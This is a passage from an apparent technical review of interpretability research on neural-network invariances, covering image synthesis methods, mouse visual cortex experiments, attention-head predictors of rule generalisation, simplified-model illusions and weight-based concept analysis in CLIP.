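A run has at most 500 rounds and takes about two minutes. The search needs both objectives. When the researchers used only the squeeze objective, the search found images with the right activation, but they were no further from the reference than the random images it started with.

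The main experiment used 77 readout units of an adversarially trained ResNet50, each giving the score for one ImageNet class. The reference for each unit was a synthetic image that excited it as strongly as possible. Ten searches per unit produced images at an average pixel distance of 271 from the reference, which is equivalent to changing every value by 0.7 in a 224 by 224 colour image with values between 0 and 1. Rotating, shifting or scaling the reference produced smaller pixel distances, and the most extreme of these changes reduced the activation much more than the searches did.

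The unit's activation still fell by 34 per cent on average, so the new images are not strictly equivalent to the reference. But the reference is an extreme case, and most of the new images still excited the unit more than 99.9 per cent of natural images do. "Invariant" here means that the response remains very strong. The squeeze also constrains only one of the network's 1,000 outputs, so the network's label can change if, for example, the "bucket" unit responds to an image even more strongly than the "cup" unit does.

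The kind of invariance depended on where the researchers applied the stretch. Stretching the pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast, stretching a middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching a late layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects. An analyst can describe these changes and test them on other images, which is not possible with noise-like metamers.

To test whether the images still showed the right object, the researchers started from natural photographs of 12 categories and recruited 25 people, who saw each image for a twentieth of a second. People recognised the adversarially trained network's images more often than the standard network's. Recognition fell as the stretch moved to deeper layers of the adversarially trained network, but was highest for the late layer of the standard network. The next table gives the percentage of images recognised by adversarially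 trained judge networks, whose answers agreed closely with people's.

| Images and the network they came from | Pixels | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamers, standard | 98.9 | 88.3 | 12.1 |
| Metamers, adversarially trained | 98.9 | 98.5 | 99.0 |
| Stretch-and-Squeeze, standard | 22.4 | 25.6 | 63.6 |
| Stretch-and-Squeeze, adversarially trained | 93.6 | 85.7 | 88.8 |

The adversarially trained network's metamers alone suggest that its invariances are nearly human at every depth. Stretch-and-Squeeze searches further from the reference image and finds more images that other observers do not recognise. In that network's late layer, its images were on average 406 units from the reference, much further than either the metamers or natural images of the same class. Much of this gap is due to the design, because a metamer search minimises the same distance that Stretch-and-Squeeze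 maximises. The comparison doesn't establish which images are further away in pixels, and a late-layer metamer that looks like noise may also be far from its reference in pixels.

### Steering a pretrained generator

Rombach and colleagues had to train a new image generator for each model whose equivalence classes they wanted to sample. Rousselot, Wendebourg and Köthe (2026), in *Show Me What You Don’t Know*, steer an existing one instead. They measure how far a generated image x̃ is from the equivalence class of a reference x with the *fiber loss*,

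L = ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖²,

where φ is the model under study, up to the layer or output of interest.

Their generator is a diffusion model or a closely related flow-matching model, which starts from noise and turns it into an image in many small steps. Before each step, their algorithm makes a correction:

1. Estimate the finished image from the current noisy one.
2. Run the estimate through φ and compute the fiber loss.
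3. Use a few steps of gradient descent to find a small change to the noisy image that reduces the loss.
4. Add this change, multiplied by a guidance strength, and let the generator remove some of the noise.

Early estimates are blurry, and comparing them with a sharp reference led to garish colours and textures on ImageNet. Rousselot and colleagues therefore add the same amount of noise to the reference and compare the two estimates. Their method takes 1.8 minutes per image. A generator trained for one model takes 0.3 minutes per image but about 14,000 minutes to train, so it is faster overall only for more than 9,000 images.

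Several of their experiments exposed invariances that ordinary test data had not. One concerned the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard score for generated images that compares them with real ones using the features of a network called Inception. Images steered to match Inception's features scored 3.8 (lower is better) on the copy of Inception used to steer them, but 33.5 on another version, where the generator scored 26.2 without steering. So the score can be far too good when a generator's errors are ones that Inception ignores. Rousselot and colleagues saw nothing concerning in the images and consider the use of Inception justified. That seems generous, because a separate classifier included the original label among its top five guesses for only 51 per cent of these images, compared with 96 per cent of real ones.

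They also studied two classifiers that detect five conditions in chest X-rays. They took X-rays that both had classified correctly, generated new ones that left the first classifier's five probabilities almost unchanged, and gave these to the second. The classifiers agreed far less on the generated X-rays than on real ones, so at least one of them ignores something it shouldn't. Two identically trained classifiers still mostly agreed on the generated X-rays. Comparing the two different classifiers only on real X-rays would therefore have overestimated how similar they are.

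One case tested the vision component of Qwen-2B, a model that answers questions about images. The reference image was an X-ray of a patient with *situs inversus*, whose heart is on the right. Earlier work had found that such models describe typical anatomy even when an image shows something rare. The X-rays generated to have similar features in the vision component showed the heart on the left, which suggests that this component barely encodes the heart's position and that the language component never receives it.

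Another possible explanation is that the generator, having presumably seen few hearts on the right, tends to put the heart on the left whatever the model encodes. Rousselot and colleagues reply that the features matched as well as they do for ordinary X-rays. But that match is loose. The fiber loss, which is a squared distance, was about 5.5, compared with 17.8 for the most similar real X-ray, so the generated X-rays were still more than half as far from the reference as that real one. The difference may include the heart's position. A simple check would be to mirror the original X-ray and measure how far its features move. If they hardly move, the model does ignore which side the heart is on.

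### Legible images and distant ones

Rousselot and colleagues define what they want to sample as

p(x̃ | h) ∝ p(x̃) if φ(x̃) = h, and 0 otherwise,

where h is the reference's representation and p is a distribution of images, in practice the one the generator has learned. The model under study determines which images qualify, and the generator determines how often each one appears. An image that the generator would practically never produce doesn't appear, even if the model treats it exactly like the reference.

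A *generative prior* is a pretrained generator that keeps synthesised inputs close to natural ones. It may also rarely reach Model C's threshold at x2 = 2, which LIME almost never reached when its samples stayed close to the input. If the generator produces values of x2 around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, only about one sample in 30,000 passes the threshold. A generative prior therefore replaces the limits of the probe dataset with those of the generator's training data, which is an improvement if that data is much more varied.

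Rousselot and colleagues observed the effect of the diffusion model's training data in a test on coloured MNIST digits, where the equivalence classes were known in advance. The model under study removed the colours from digits whose colour depended on the background. Guidance produced closer matches than generators trained specially for the task. But when the diffusion model was trained on digits with unrelated colours, the generated backgrounds followed the correct distribution less well. The studied model's equivalence classes were the same in both cases, but an observer would have seen a different selection of their members.

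Searching without a prior has the opposite problem. In another test, Rousselot and colleagues improved the match of a generated digit by gradient descent on its pixels. This lowered the fiber loss, but only by changing isolated pixels in ways that mean nothing to a person. When they instead adjusted the digit in an autoencoder's compressed representation, they got a smooth image with corrected colours. They prefer the second version because they are looking for meaningful variation, but the first also belongs to the equivalence class, and an attacker could use it.

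Noise-like results also depend partly on the search. Every equivalence class contains at least one natural image, the reference itself, so a metamer that looks like static doesn't mean that the class contains only static. Unnatural images vastly outnumber natural ones, so a search that starts from noise and doesn't favour natural images will usually produce an unnatural one. The decline in recognisability across layers is better evidence about the network, because Feather and colleagues started from the same kind of noise each time and obtained recognisable images from early stages.

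Stretch-and-Squeeze compromises by using an older and weaker generator. It avoids diffusion models because a strong prior may add photorealistic detail that the unit does not encode. Even the weaker generator visibly affects the images. Images that strongly excite a standard network usually contain fine, high-frequency patterns, to which these networks are known to respond. The Stretch-and-Squeeze images had none because the generator removed them.

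| | Metamers from noise | Stretch-and-Squeeze | Guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the reference | No push away from it | Maximised, often beyond the distance between natural images | No push away, limited to what the generator produces |
| Legibility | Often like noise for late layers | Depends on the network and the layer | High |
| Diversity | Depends on the random start | High for middle layers, lower for pixels | Follows the generator's training data |
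| Exactness of the match | Correlations usually close to 1, across a whole layer | One unit, 34 per cent below the reference | On ImageNet, about half as far away as the nearest real image |

None of these methods covers much of an equivalence class. For a single unit and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the class generally has 150,527 dimensions. The part of the class that the Stretch-and-Squeeze generator can produce has at most 4,095. The researchers collected 500 images per layer for one unit and used a nonlinear method to estimate the dimension of each set, which came out between 10 and 30. Such estimates tend to be too low for small samples, but the images probably covered only a small part of the class.

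Differences among the generated images are better evidence than similarities. If the match is close and the background changes, the model is ignoring that change, whatever generator produced it. If something never changes, either the model encodes it or the generator never varies it. In images matched to DINOv2, a widely used vision model, Rousselot and colleagues found that the main object stayed in the same place. ImageNet photographs show objects in many positions, so DINOv2 probably encodes position. If no dog appeared upside down, we could conclude nothing, because a generator trained on ImageNet seldom produces upside-down dogs.

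A loose match weakens even the first inference. For Model B, which returns x1 + 5·x2, a search that accepts errors of up to 0.25 would treat (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.05) as equivalent, and would therefore suggest that x2 can change freely. The risk is greater when the reference input is unusual. When the references were photographs that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the images matched to DINOv2 and ResNet50 were about 70 per cent as far from the reference as the nearest real image was.

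### When a search finds nothing

A successful search proves that the model treats at least two particular inputs alike, up to the remaining error. A search may fail because no such inputs exist, or because it got stuck, stopped too early or could not produce them. In the Stretch-and-Squeeze experiments, 63 per cent of the pixel-space searches for the adversarially trained network and 87 per cent for the standard one reached the limit of 500 rounds without meeting their target. Searches for the late layer failed much less often. These rates alone do not show that either network has few invariances in pixel space.

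Besides changing node features, Xu and colleagues tried to change a graph's links while keeping the activations of two graph networks the same. The resulting graphs were nearly 100 per cent structurally similar to the originals, but only about 80 per cent of the predicted labels matched. They take this to suggest that "structure metamers do not exist for these models".

A small counterexample shows why this doesn't follow. Six nodes with identical features can be linked either in one ring or in two separate triangles. In both graphs every node has two neighbours with the same features as its own, so a standard graph network computes the same values for every node in both. The two graphs are metamers with different structures. They would also count as identical under the similarity measure that Xu and colleagues used, because it too compares nodes only through their neighbourhoods. The measure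 is therefore a poor guide to how much the links have changed. Real nodes usually have different features, so exact pairs may be rare in the datasets they studied, but failing to find such pairs doesn't show that none exist.

A failed search is more informative if the same method has succeeded on models with known invariances. The coloured digits provide a partial test of this kind, because the researchers knew which images the search should find. If a method reliably finds planted invariances of a certain kind and then finds none in a comparable model, that is some evidence that the model has none of that kind. This evidence covers only invariances similar to the planted ones and images the generator can produce.

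### Predictions tested in a living animal

Running a synthesised image through the same network again only confirms the match that the search already optimised. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) had a more independent test in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, because they wanted to explain a living brain and the network was only a model of it.

They showed mice 5,100 natural images and recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Overnight, they trained networks to predict each neuron's response. For each neuron, they then synthesised 20 images that differed from each other as much as possible while keeping the predicted response to each image at or above 85 per cent of the neuron's strongest predicted response. The next day, they showed these images to the same mice and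 recorded the same neurons.

Across 500 neurons from eight mice, the synthesised images produced on average 75 per cent of the response to the neuron's most exciting image, somewhat less than predicted. Two kinds of control image produced weaker responses, although they were closer in pixels to the most exciting image than the synthesised images were. Images made by changing the most exciting image in random directions produced 55 per cent as much response as the synthesised ones, and natural image patches produced 63 per cent as much. The neurons therefore tolerated particular kinds of change, not just small changes. A classifier that read the activity of the whole population distinguished two images for the same neuron with a median accuracy of 80 per cent, so the mice's visual system could also tell the images apart.

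Natural images alone would have revealed much less. Ding and colleagues ran 41 million natural image crops through their model, and only 0.006 per cent reached the 85 per cent level. Most neurons had no more than 20 such crops. These crops resembled the synthesised images but were less varied, which suggests that the search extended an invariance present in natural images rather than creating an artificial one. The synthesised images also stayed similar when the researchers changed the starting image, the network's architecture or the method of synthesis.

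The researchers then noticed that, in many neurons, one part of the visual field seemed to require a fixed pattern, while the other accepted any crop of a certain texture. New images built to this rule produced 86 per cent of the response to the original synthesised images. Images built on the simpler rule that the whole field accepts shifted texture produced only 31 per cent. The researchers could therefore use the recordings to reject a plausible description of the invariance as well as to support a better one.

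An analyst can take the same step with an artificial network by describing in words or a formula what the synthesised images have in common, constructing new inputs from that description alone, and checking whether the network treats them alike. A description that passes this test is confirmed only for the kinds of input tried. The mouse study tried images that strongly excite a neuron, so it does not show how the same neurons respond when the fixed pattern is absent and the texture varies.

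## Predicting unseen behaviour from a model's internals

The searches in the last two sections all ran the model on new inputs. Li and colleagues, who trained the 270 bracket networks, tried to avoid this by examining each network's internals while it processed familiar strings, then predicting which rule it would follow on strings of a new kind. Their results are the strongest case for the view that a model's internals on observed data can reveal an invariance outside that data.

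Networks that count brackets are invariant to their order, whereas networks that check nesting accept "()" but reject ")(". This difference doesn't show on the training data, which exclude strings that have equal counts but aren't properly nested. Reordering a string with unequal counts leaves the counts unequal, so both rules still reject it. Reordering a properly nested string gives either another nested string, which both rules accept, or one of the excluded strings. Apart from rare errors, all 270 networks therefore look invariant to order on the data. But most reorderings of a nested string lie outside the data. With ten pairs of brackets, only one ordering in 11 is properly nested.

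### Attention heads that track nesting

Transformers move information between positions through components called attention heads. For each position, a head computes weights that add up to 1 and determine how much information it takes from each of the other positions. Li and colleagues read these weights at the end-of-string marker, where the network produces its output.

A position violates the nesting rule if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. In the familiar string "()))", the third and fourth symbols are violations. A head tracks violations on this string if its weights on them are all higher than its other weights, as with 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, or all lower. Li and colleagues call a head *hierarchical* if it does this on at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that contain both violations and other positions. A network that only counts brackets does not need to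 distinguish violations from other positions, so a hierarchical head should be a sign that the network uses the nesting rule.

They checked this on 1,000 new strings with equal counts but incorrect nesting. Only three of the 270 networks rejected all of the strings, and 66 accepted all of them, so Li and colleagues counted a network as following the nesting rule if it rejected more than half. One-layer networks had no hierarchical heads and did not learn the rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head followed the rule, and 68 per cent of those that followed the rule had such a head.

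A hierarchical head is thus strong evidence against order invariance, but the lack of one is weaker evidence for invariance, because about a third of the nesting networks also lacked one. Earlier work had shown that a Transformer can check nesting with almost uniform attention, in which case its attention would show no hierarchical pattern.

Li and colleagues also tested the rule on networks that weren't used to set it up. They repeatedly split the 270 networks into 150 for fitting and 120 for testing, and compared three predictors. The first was whether a network had a hierarchical head. The second used five simple attention statistics, such as the largest weight, and the third used only each network's depth, width and weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training). They scored each predictor by the probability that it ranks a random nesting network above a random one that doesn't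 nest, so 0.5 is chance.

| Predictor | Random split | Unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings predicted the rule better than the network's internals did when those settings were familiar. The internals were useful when the settings were new, although both predictors became less reliable.

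The prediction for each network used only its behaviour on familiar strings, but to fit the attention statistics, Li and colleagues also needed other networks whose outputs on the new strings they already knew. The head rule needed no such fitting, but they designed it knowing which two rules were possible. An auditor with one large model usually has neither a population of similar models nor a short list of possible rules.

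The sceptic's argument about pairs of models still applies. One could give a nesting network an extra unit that stays at zero on every familiar string and reverses the network's classification of the new ones. The attention weights on familiar strings would be the same, so a prediction based on them would be wrong. Attention patterns are informative here because training seldom produces such a network. Li and colleagues had to establish that by experiment.

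### Turning statements into questions

The second experiment used 79 larger Transformers, each with about 19 million parameters, that turn English statements into questions. For "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", the right output is "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A network can produce this output by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or by moving the main clause's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule).

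The two rules turn "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into different questions. The hierarchical rule starts the question with "Does", and the linear rule starts it with "Doesn't". Changing "doesn't sing" to "does sing" changes this first word under the linear rule but not under the hierarchical one, so the rules also differ in an invariance.

Li and colleagues looked for heads in the first three layers that put more than 0.2 of their attention on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80 per cent of familiar sentences. They found such a head in 59 of the 79 networks. Of these 59, 76 per cent mostly followed the hierarchical rule on new sentences. Of all the networks that mostly followed the rule on new sentences, 85 per cent had such a head.

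This result is much weaker than the one for brackets. The percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 networks were hierarchical, so guessing "hierarchical" every time would be right for 67 per cent of them. Using the head raises this to only about 72 per cent. One likely reason is that the main clause's auxiliary is also the first auxiliary in every familiar sentence, so a head's attention to it does not reveal whether the head is tracking the main clause's auxiliary or the first one. In the bracket experiment, the familiar strings contained violations at varied positions, so a head's attention to them was informative.

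### Networks that neither count nor nest

Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 judged new strings by their first symbol, which shows how a prediction from familiar data can fail. The other 12 learned to count, as did every one-layer network trained with weight decay.

Li and colleagues suspect that the first-symbol rule is left over from early training. A network may have used it until it learned a better rule, then learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. Consistent with this, many one-layer networks that ended up counting appeared to go through a first-symbol phase during training. Weight decay tends to remove parts of a network that no longer reduce the training error, which would explain why the rule survived only in networks trained without weight decay.

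These 18 networks have no hierarchical heads, so the head rule correctly predicts that they don't check nesting. Moving a closing bracket to the front of a new string still changes their output, so they are not invariant to order. Inferring from the missing heads that they count brackets, and therefore ignore order, would wrongly assume that nesting and counting are the only possible rules.

### Prediction without causation

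A pattern can predict what a network does without causing it. Li and colleagues tested for causes by ablation, disabling part of a network to see what changes. They made every attention head attend equally to all earlier positions and measured how many new strings the network still rejected.

The effect of ablating hierarchical heads depended on their type. A *violation-detecting* head always gives violations more weight. A *sign-matching* head does so only if the string's last symbol is a violation, and otherwise gives the other positions more weight. Ablation weakened the nesting behaviour in networks with violation-detecting heads, as one would expect if the heads helped to produce it. It strengthened the behaviour in networks with sign-matching heads, so these heads interfere with nesting even though their presence indicates it.

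That reversal appears when one classifies heads by what they do on the new strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on new ones. When Li and colleagues instead classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, which is all a prediction can use, ablating either type tended to weaken nesting. The contrast between predicting and causing is therefore weaker for the heads an analyst would have found. In the question networks, ablating the predictive heads changed behaviour on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so the pattern there predicted behaviour slightly but seemed to have no causal role.

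Causal tests on familiar data have a similar problem. Ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average but had large effects on new ones. The two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that networks contain backup mechanisms that work on familiar strings but are unreliable elsewhere. So even if disabling a head changes nothing on familiar data, the head could easily matter on new data.

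Predictive and causal explanations therefore support different conclusions. Li and colleagues compare their approach with genetics, where red hair is associated with a different tolerance for painkillers. A doctor could use hair colour to adjust a dose, but dyeing a patient's hair would not change their tolerance. Likewise, a hierarchical head can help predict whether a network ignores order, but this does not show that removing the head would make the network ignore order. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) regard successfully forecasting a model's properties from its training as a necessary but not sufficient sign of understanding, since one can fit a curve to past results without knowing what causes them.

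### Simplified models that stop matching

Many interpretations start by replacing part of a model with something simpler. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a simplification that matches the model on familiar data also matches it on new data.

They trained small two-layer Transformers to predict the right closing bracket in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. This requires finding the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. An attention head does this by comparing a *query* vector at the current position with a *key* vector at each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets.

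Friedman and colleagues collected the queries and keys from 1,000 training strings, found the directions in which they varied most, and projected every query and key onto only those directions. They then compared this simplified model with the original. With only four directions, it made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings whose bracket structure had occurred in training. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. On deeper nesting, the original was about 75 per cent accurate, and a simplified model with eight directions got some cases wrong at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right.

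Projection makes the simplified model invariant to every change in the discarded directions. The original model lacks this invariance, but the difference rarely affects its predictions on familiar structures. An analyst who studied the simplified model would therefore wrongly attribute the invariance to the original. Friedman and colleagues found that the leading directions captured coarse properties, such as whether the depth was odd or even, whereas the original model needed finer distinctions to handle new strings.

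Collecting queries and keys from more varied strings might help, but Friedman and colleagues warn that it may not be enough. The method will discard a property that accounts for little of the variation, even if the property matters for new inputs.

One simplification, which used no data, gave all of a head's attention to the single best-matching position. It matched the original model on new structures but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so an analyst relying on it would have overestimated how well the model handles deeper nesting. So a simplification that uses no data isn't guaranteed to stay accurate.

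The researchers repeated the test with larger models that predict the next character of code. They trained these on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplified heads matched the original less well in the new languages, most clearly for tasks such as repeating a name from earlier in the code. For one head, agreement on repeated words was 75 per cent in Java and as low as 61 per cent in a new language. Java code with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, perhaps because other clues in human-written code also indicate which bracket comes next.

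These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, who only had to tell which of two known rules a network mostly followed. A simplified model has to reproduce individual predictions, and a rough description of the internals is less likely to be enough for that.

### Causal variables in a language model

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found causal information more useful than Li and colleagues did. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, they predicted when the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly after a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing dollar signs with lira signs in a question about prices. An error after such a change often means that the model is not invariant to it.

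One of their tasks is to decide whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Earlier research had found that language models solve it by checking the price against each bound and combining the results. To find where the model stores one of these results, Huang and colleagues ran it on two familiar questions and copied part of its activations from one run into the other. If that part stores "the price is above the lower bound", copying it should change the answer in a predictable way. They searched for the part of the activations that most often had the predicted effect when copied.

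Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, uses this part to judge the answer to a new question:

1. Run the model on the new question and record the activations in the relevant part.
2. Copy them into runs on k familiar questions that the model answers correctly.
3. Compute the share of runs in which the answer changes, or stays the same, as the stored result implies.

Suppose the price in the new question is below the lower bound. If the model has stored this properly, copying what it stored into a familiar question should change the answer from "yes" to "no". If the answer often doesn't change, the model probably hasn't used its usual procedure on the new question, and its answer there is less trustworthy.

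Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's own confidence and with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the end of the question. The next table gives each method's scores on familiar questions and then on changed ones, using the best variant where a method had several. The score is the probability that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

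| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency sign | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Identifying a recipient, names in another language | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, different worked examples | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.92 → 0.93 |
| Exam questions, added distraction | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 |

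Counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of ten such tests. Its advantage was smallest on tasks where researchers knew least about how the model solves them, such as the exam questions, which cover subjects from law to algebra.

Causal features account for only part of the improvement. For prices with a new currency sign, the ordinary probe scored 0.63, a probe trained on the causal part of the activations scored 0.69, and counterfactual simulation scored 0.86, so most of the gain came from running the model again with copied activations. But for names in another language, moving the probe to the causal part raised its score from 0.61 to 0.81.

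Unlike Li and colleagues, Huang and colleagues read the model's activations on the new question. They show that a mechanism found on familiar data can help interpret how the model processes a new input, but not that it can predict the model's behaviour before the model is run. Anyone who can run the new question can also check the invariance directly by asking it once with dollar signs and once with lira signs. Their method also estimates whether the answer is right, which is useful when nobody knows the right answer.

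### Other tests on large language models

Other attempts to predict language models' errors from their activations have had mixed results. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tested classifiers that detect made-up answers. The classifiers were close to random outside their training data, even on similar question-answering tasks. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) tested probes that judge whether generated code is correct. These stayed well above chance when moved from one programming benchmark to another, and occasionally did even better on the new one.

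Both studies used the model's activations on the new inputs, so even the successful probes do not show that familiar data are enough to predict unseen behaviour. Together, the studies suggest that researchers need to test whether a probe transfers for each task.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* proposes using a model's invariances to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar data. If f(Tx) = f(x), anyone who knows the output for x also knows the output for Tx, without running the model on Tx. But this works only if the equation holds for the new inputs, and whether it does is what we are trying to find out.

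Predicting how training will change a model's behaviour is harder still. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) notes that the effects of training have repeatedly surprised researchers. For example, training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it misbehave in many unrelated situations. The paper concludes that such predictions still rely on rules of thumb from earlier experiments.

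### Reading the weights without data

A model's weights don't change with the data it processes, so analysing the weights alone might avoid these problems. *From Weights to Concepts* applies this approach to the last four of the 24 layers in CLIP's image encoder.

At each position, the model has a vector x of 1,024 numbers. An attention head multiplies x by a matrix W before passing the result on to other positions. Singular value decomposition rewrites this product as

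xW = Σᵢ σᵢ (x·uᵢ) vᵢ,

where each uᵢ is a direction that the head reads, vᵢ is the direction in which it writes the result, and σᵢ is the strength of the connection. Each head has only 64 such pairs. If a change to x is perpendicular to all 64 reading directions, every x·uᵢ stays the same, and so does xW. That leaves 960 directions that W ignores. This follows from the weights, so it holds for every input, including those unlike any data.

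But this is an invariance of one matrix, and it doesn't necessarily hold for the whole model. Before the multiplication, the model rescales x by an amount that depends on all of x's components, so even an ignored direction can change the strength of the result. Other matrices determine how strongly the head attends to each position, and they may respond to directions that W ignores. Each layer also has 16 heads, which together could read all 1,024 directions. Finally, x is a vector deep inside CLIP, so finding which changes to an image move it only in ignored directions would require tracing those changes through the earlier layers.

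People also need to know what the directions mean, and this is where data return. The method describes each writing direction as a weighted sum of a few concepts, chosen to fit the direction and to be related to each other. One direction, for example, became a mixture of "late december", "winterwear", "barren trees in winter" and similar phrases. These names depend on data in several ways:

- The concepts come from ConceptNet, a database with about 1.35 million entries. A direction can only get a name that is in the list. Some smaller lists leave out violent and sexual content, so they could not name the directions in which CLIP encodes it.
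- CLIP's text encoder turns the concepts into vectors, and it learned to do so from captioned images.
- CLIP's vectors for images and texts lie in different regions, so the method subtracts an average from each before comparing them. It computes the average for images from CC12M, a large collection of web images.

A two-dimensional example shows how the average can matter. Subtracting an average of (0.6, 0) from the direction (1, 0) leaves (0.4, 0), which points the same way. Subtracting the average of a different image collection, (0.6, 0.4), leaves (0.4, −0.4), which points 45 degrees away and may match a different concept. The effect on CLIP depends on how far apart the averages of real collections are.

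The dependence on data is still weaker than in TCAV or a sparse autoencoder, where the data determine the directions. Here the data affect only the directions' names, so a direction that no available image activates would still appear in the decomposition, though perhaps with a misleading name.

To test the names, the researchers had a language model pick out the directions whose names referred to backgrounds or locations, and removed these from CLIP. CLIP then classified images of birds on backgrounds unlike their natural habitat, such as water birds on land. Accuracy on the most difficult group of images rose from 47.9 to 70.6 per cent, whereas removing the same number of directions at random lowered it to 45.1. The names therefore correctly identified directions through which CLIP responds to the background, and removing those directions brought CLIP closer to being invariant to it.

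A similar edit to remove violent, sexual and other unsafe content had much less effect. It was meant to make CLIP return the matching safe image even when the query text was unsafe. CLIP ranked that image in its top ten results for 29.3 per cent of unsafe queries before the edit and 29.5 per cent after it. A version of CLIP trained for this purpose did so for 46.3 per cent. Either the names missed many of the relevant directions, or CLIP also encodes such content in parts that the edit did not change.

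## Whether learned invariances carry over to new inputs

The sceptic's argument relies on pairs of networks that agree on the data and differ elsewhere, but how much it matters in practice depends on which networks training tends to produce. An explanation limited to the data would be a fair guide to the rest of the input space if invariances learned on the data usually held there, but not if they usually broke down.

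The direct test is to train a network on transformed copies of images, check that it has learned to ignore the transformation, and then see whether it also ignores the transformation on images of another kind. Several groups ran such tests on small networks between 2020 and 2023, and their results conflict.

### From digits to clothes

The experiment in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* used fully connected networks, in which each unit receives input from every unit of the previous layer. The researchers trained each network on either MNIST digits or FashionMNIST clothes, adding copies of every image rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. They then measured how much its predictions varied across the four orientations of each test image. The variance was low on the kind of images used in training, but when networks learning digits were tested on clothes, it rose as training went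 on. The variance also depended much more on the random starting weights when the images were unfamiliar.

The rise doesn't necessarily mean training destroyed an invariance. An untrained network gives similar outputs to almost everything, so its variance starts low. As it learns to give confident answers about digits, its answers about clothes probably become more extreme too, so a rotation can change them more.

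*On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* examined the breakdown in smaller steps, by blending the digits with clothes in increasing proportions. It compared three kinds of five-layer, fully connected network:

- *Augmentation*: the network trains on transformed copies of the images.
- *Penalty*: training also penalises any difference between the outputs for an image x and its transformed copy gx.
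- *Built-in*: the first layer shares its weights across the transformations and pools the results, so the output can't depend on the transformation.

The invariance learned from augmentation alone deteriorated rapidly, even when the inputs were only slightly mixed with clothes. The other two kinds of network kept a low invariance error under much larger shifts.

The researchers measured that error in several ways. The *logit error* is the average of ½‖f(x) − f(gx)‖², where f(x) is the logits. The *distribution error* compares the resulting probabilities and can be small even when the logit error is large. For example, the logits (20, 0) and (10, 0) differ by 10, but both give the first class a probability above 0.9999. *Saliency similarity* compares attribution maps for the image and its transformed copy, with 1 for a perfect match. The next table gives results on digits, before any blending,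 for quarter turns and for horizontal shifts that wrap around the image.

| Network | Accuracy (turns / shifts) | Logit error | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 94.0 / 96.2 | 98.6 / 50.8 | 0.17 / 0.57 |
| Penalty | 87.9 / 93.1 | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Built-in | 94.6 / 96.6 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

A logit error of 98.6 corresponds to a typical distance of about 14 between the two sets of logits, so the augmented networks' logits were not invariant even on digits. The networks had learned to give rotated digits the right label and fairly similar probabilities, but they had no stricter invariance to carry over to clothes.

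The penalty worked better, but for quarter turns it lowered accuracy by six percentage points. The researchers attribute this to a loss of sensitivity to *all* changes, which they measured by the largest effect that a small input change can have on the logits. They found this general loss by experiment, and their proof for a linear network shows only that the penalty can't increase this largest effect. In that network, the penalty removes the response to the difference x − gx and doesn't affect the response to perpendicular changes. The general loss of sensitivity weakens the evidence for transfer, because a network that reacts less to everything will have a lower invariance error on clothes regardless of what it has learned about rotation.

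### Comparing saliency maps

The saliency comparison tests an invariance with an explanation method. The researchers computed integrated gradients for an image and its rotated copy, kept only the strongest values, smoothed the maps, and turned the second map back to the original orientation. They conclude from the maps' similarity of 0.17 that the augmented networks had learned separate features for each orientation. Activations in the second-to-last layer support this, since those for rotated copies of one digit could lie far apart while staying within the region of the correct class.

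If f(gx) = f(x) for every input, the two maps must match. Differentiating both sides gives

gᵀ∇f(gx) = ∇f(x),

so the gradient at the rotated image is the original gradient, rotated. The same holds at every point on the way to a black baseline, which doesn't change when rotated. Apart from numerical error, a mismatch therefore proves that the invariance fails close to the image or somewhere on the path to the baseline, and most of that path lies outside the data. The test could thus expose a network whose outputs agree perfectly on all rotated test images. A match proves much less, because the invariance may fail at inputs that neither map uses.

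In this experiment, the networks with matching maps were also the ones that kept their invariance when the inputs shifted to clothes. This is weak evidence that matching maps predict transfer, because the penalty could have caused both the matching and the transfer. The researchers had increased the penalty until the similarity reached at least 0.95.

### Evidence that invariances do carry over

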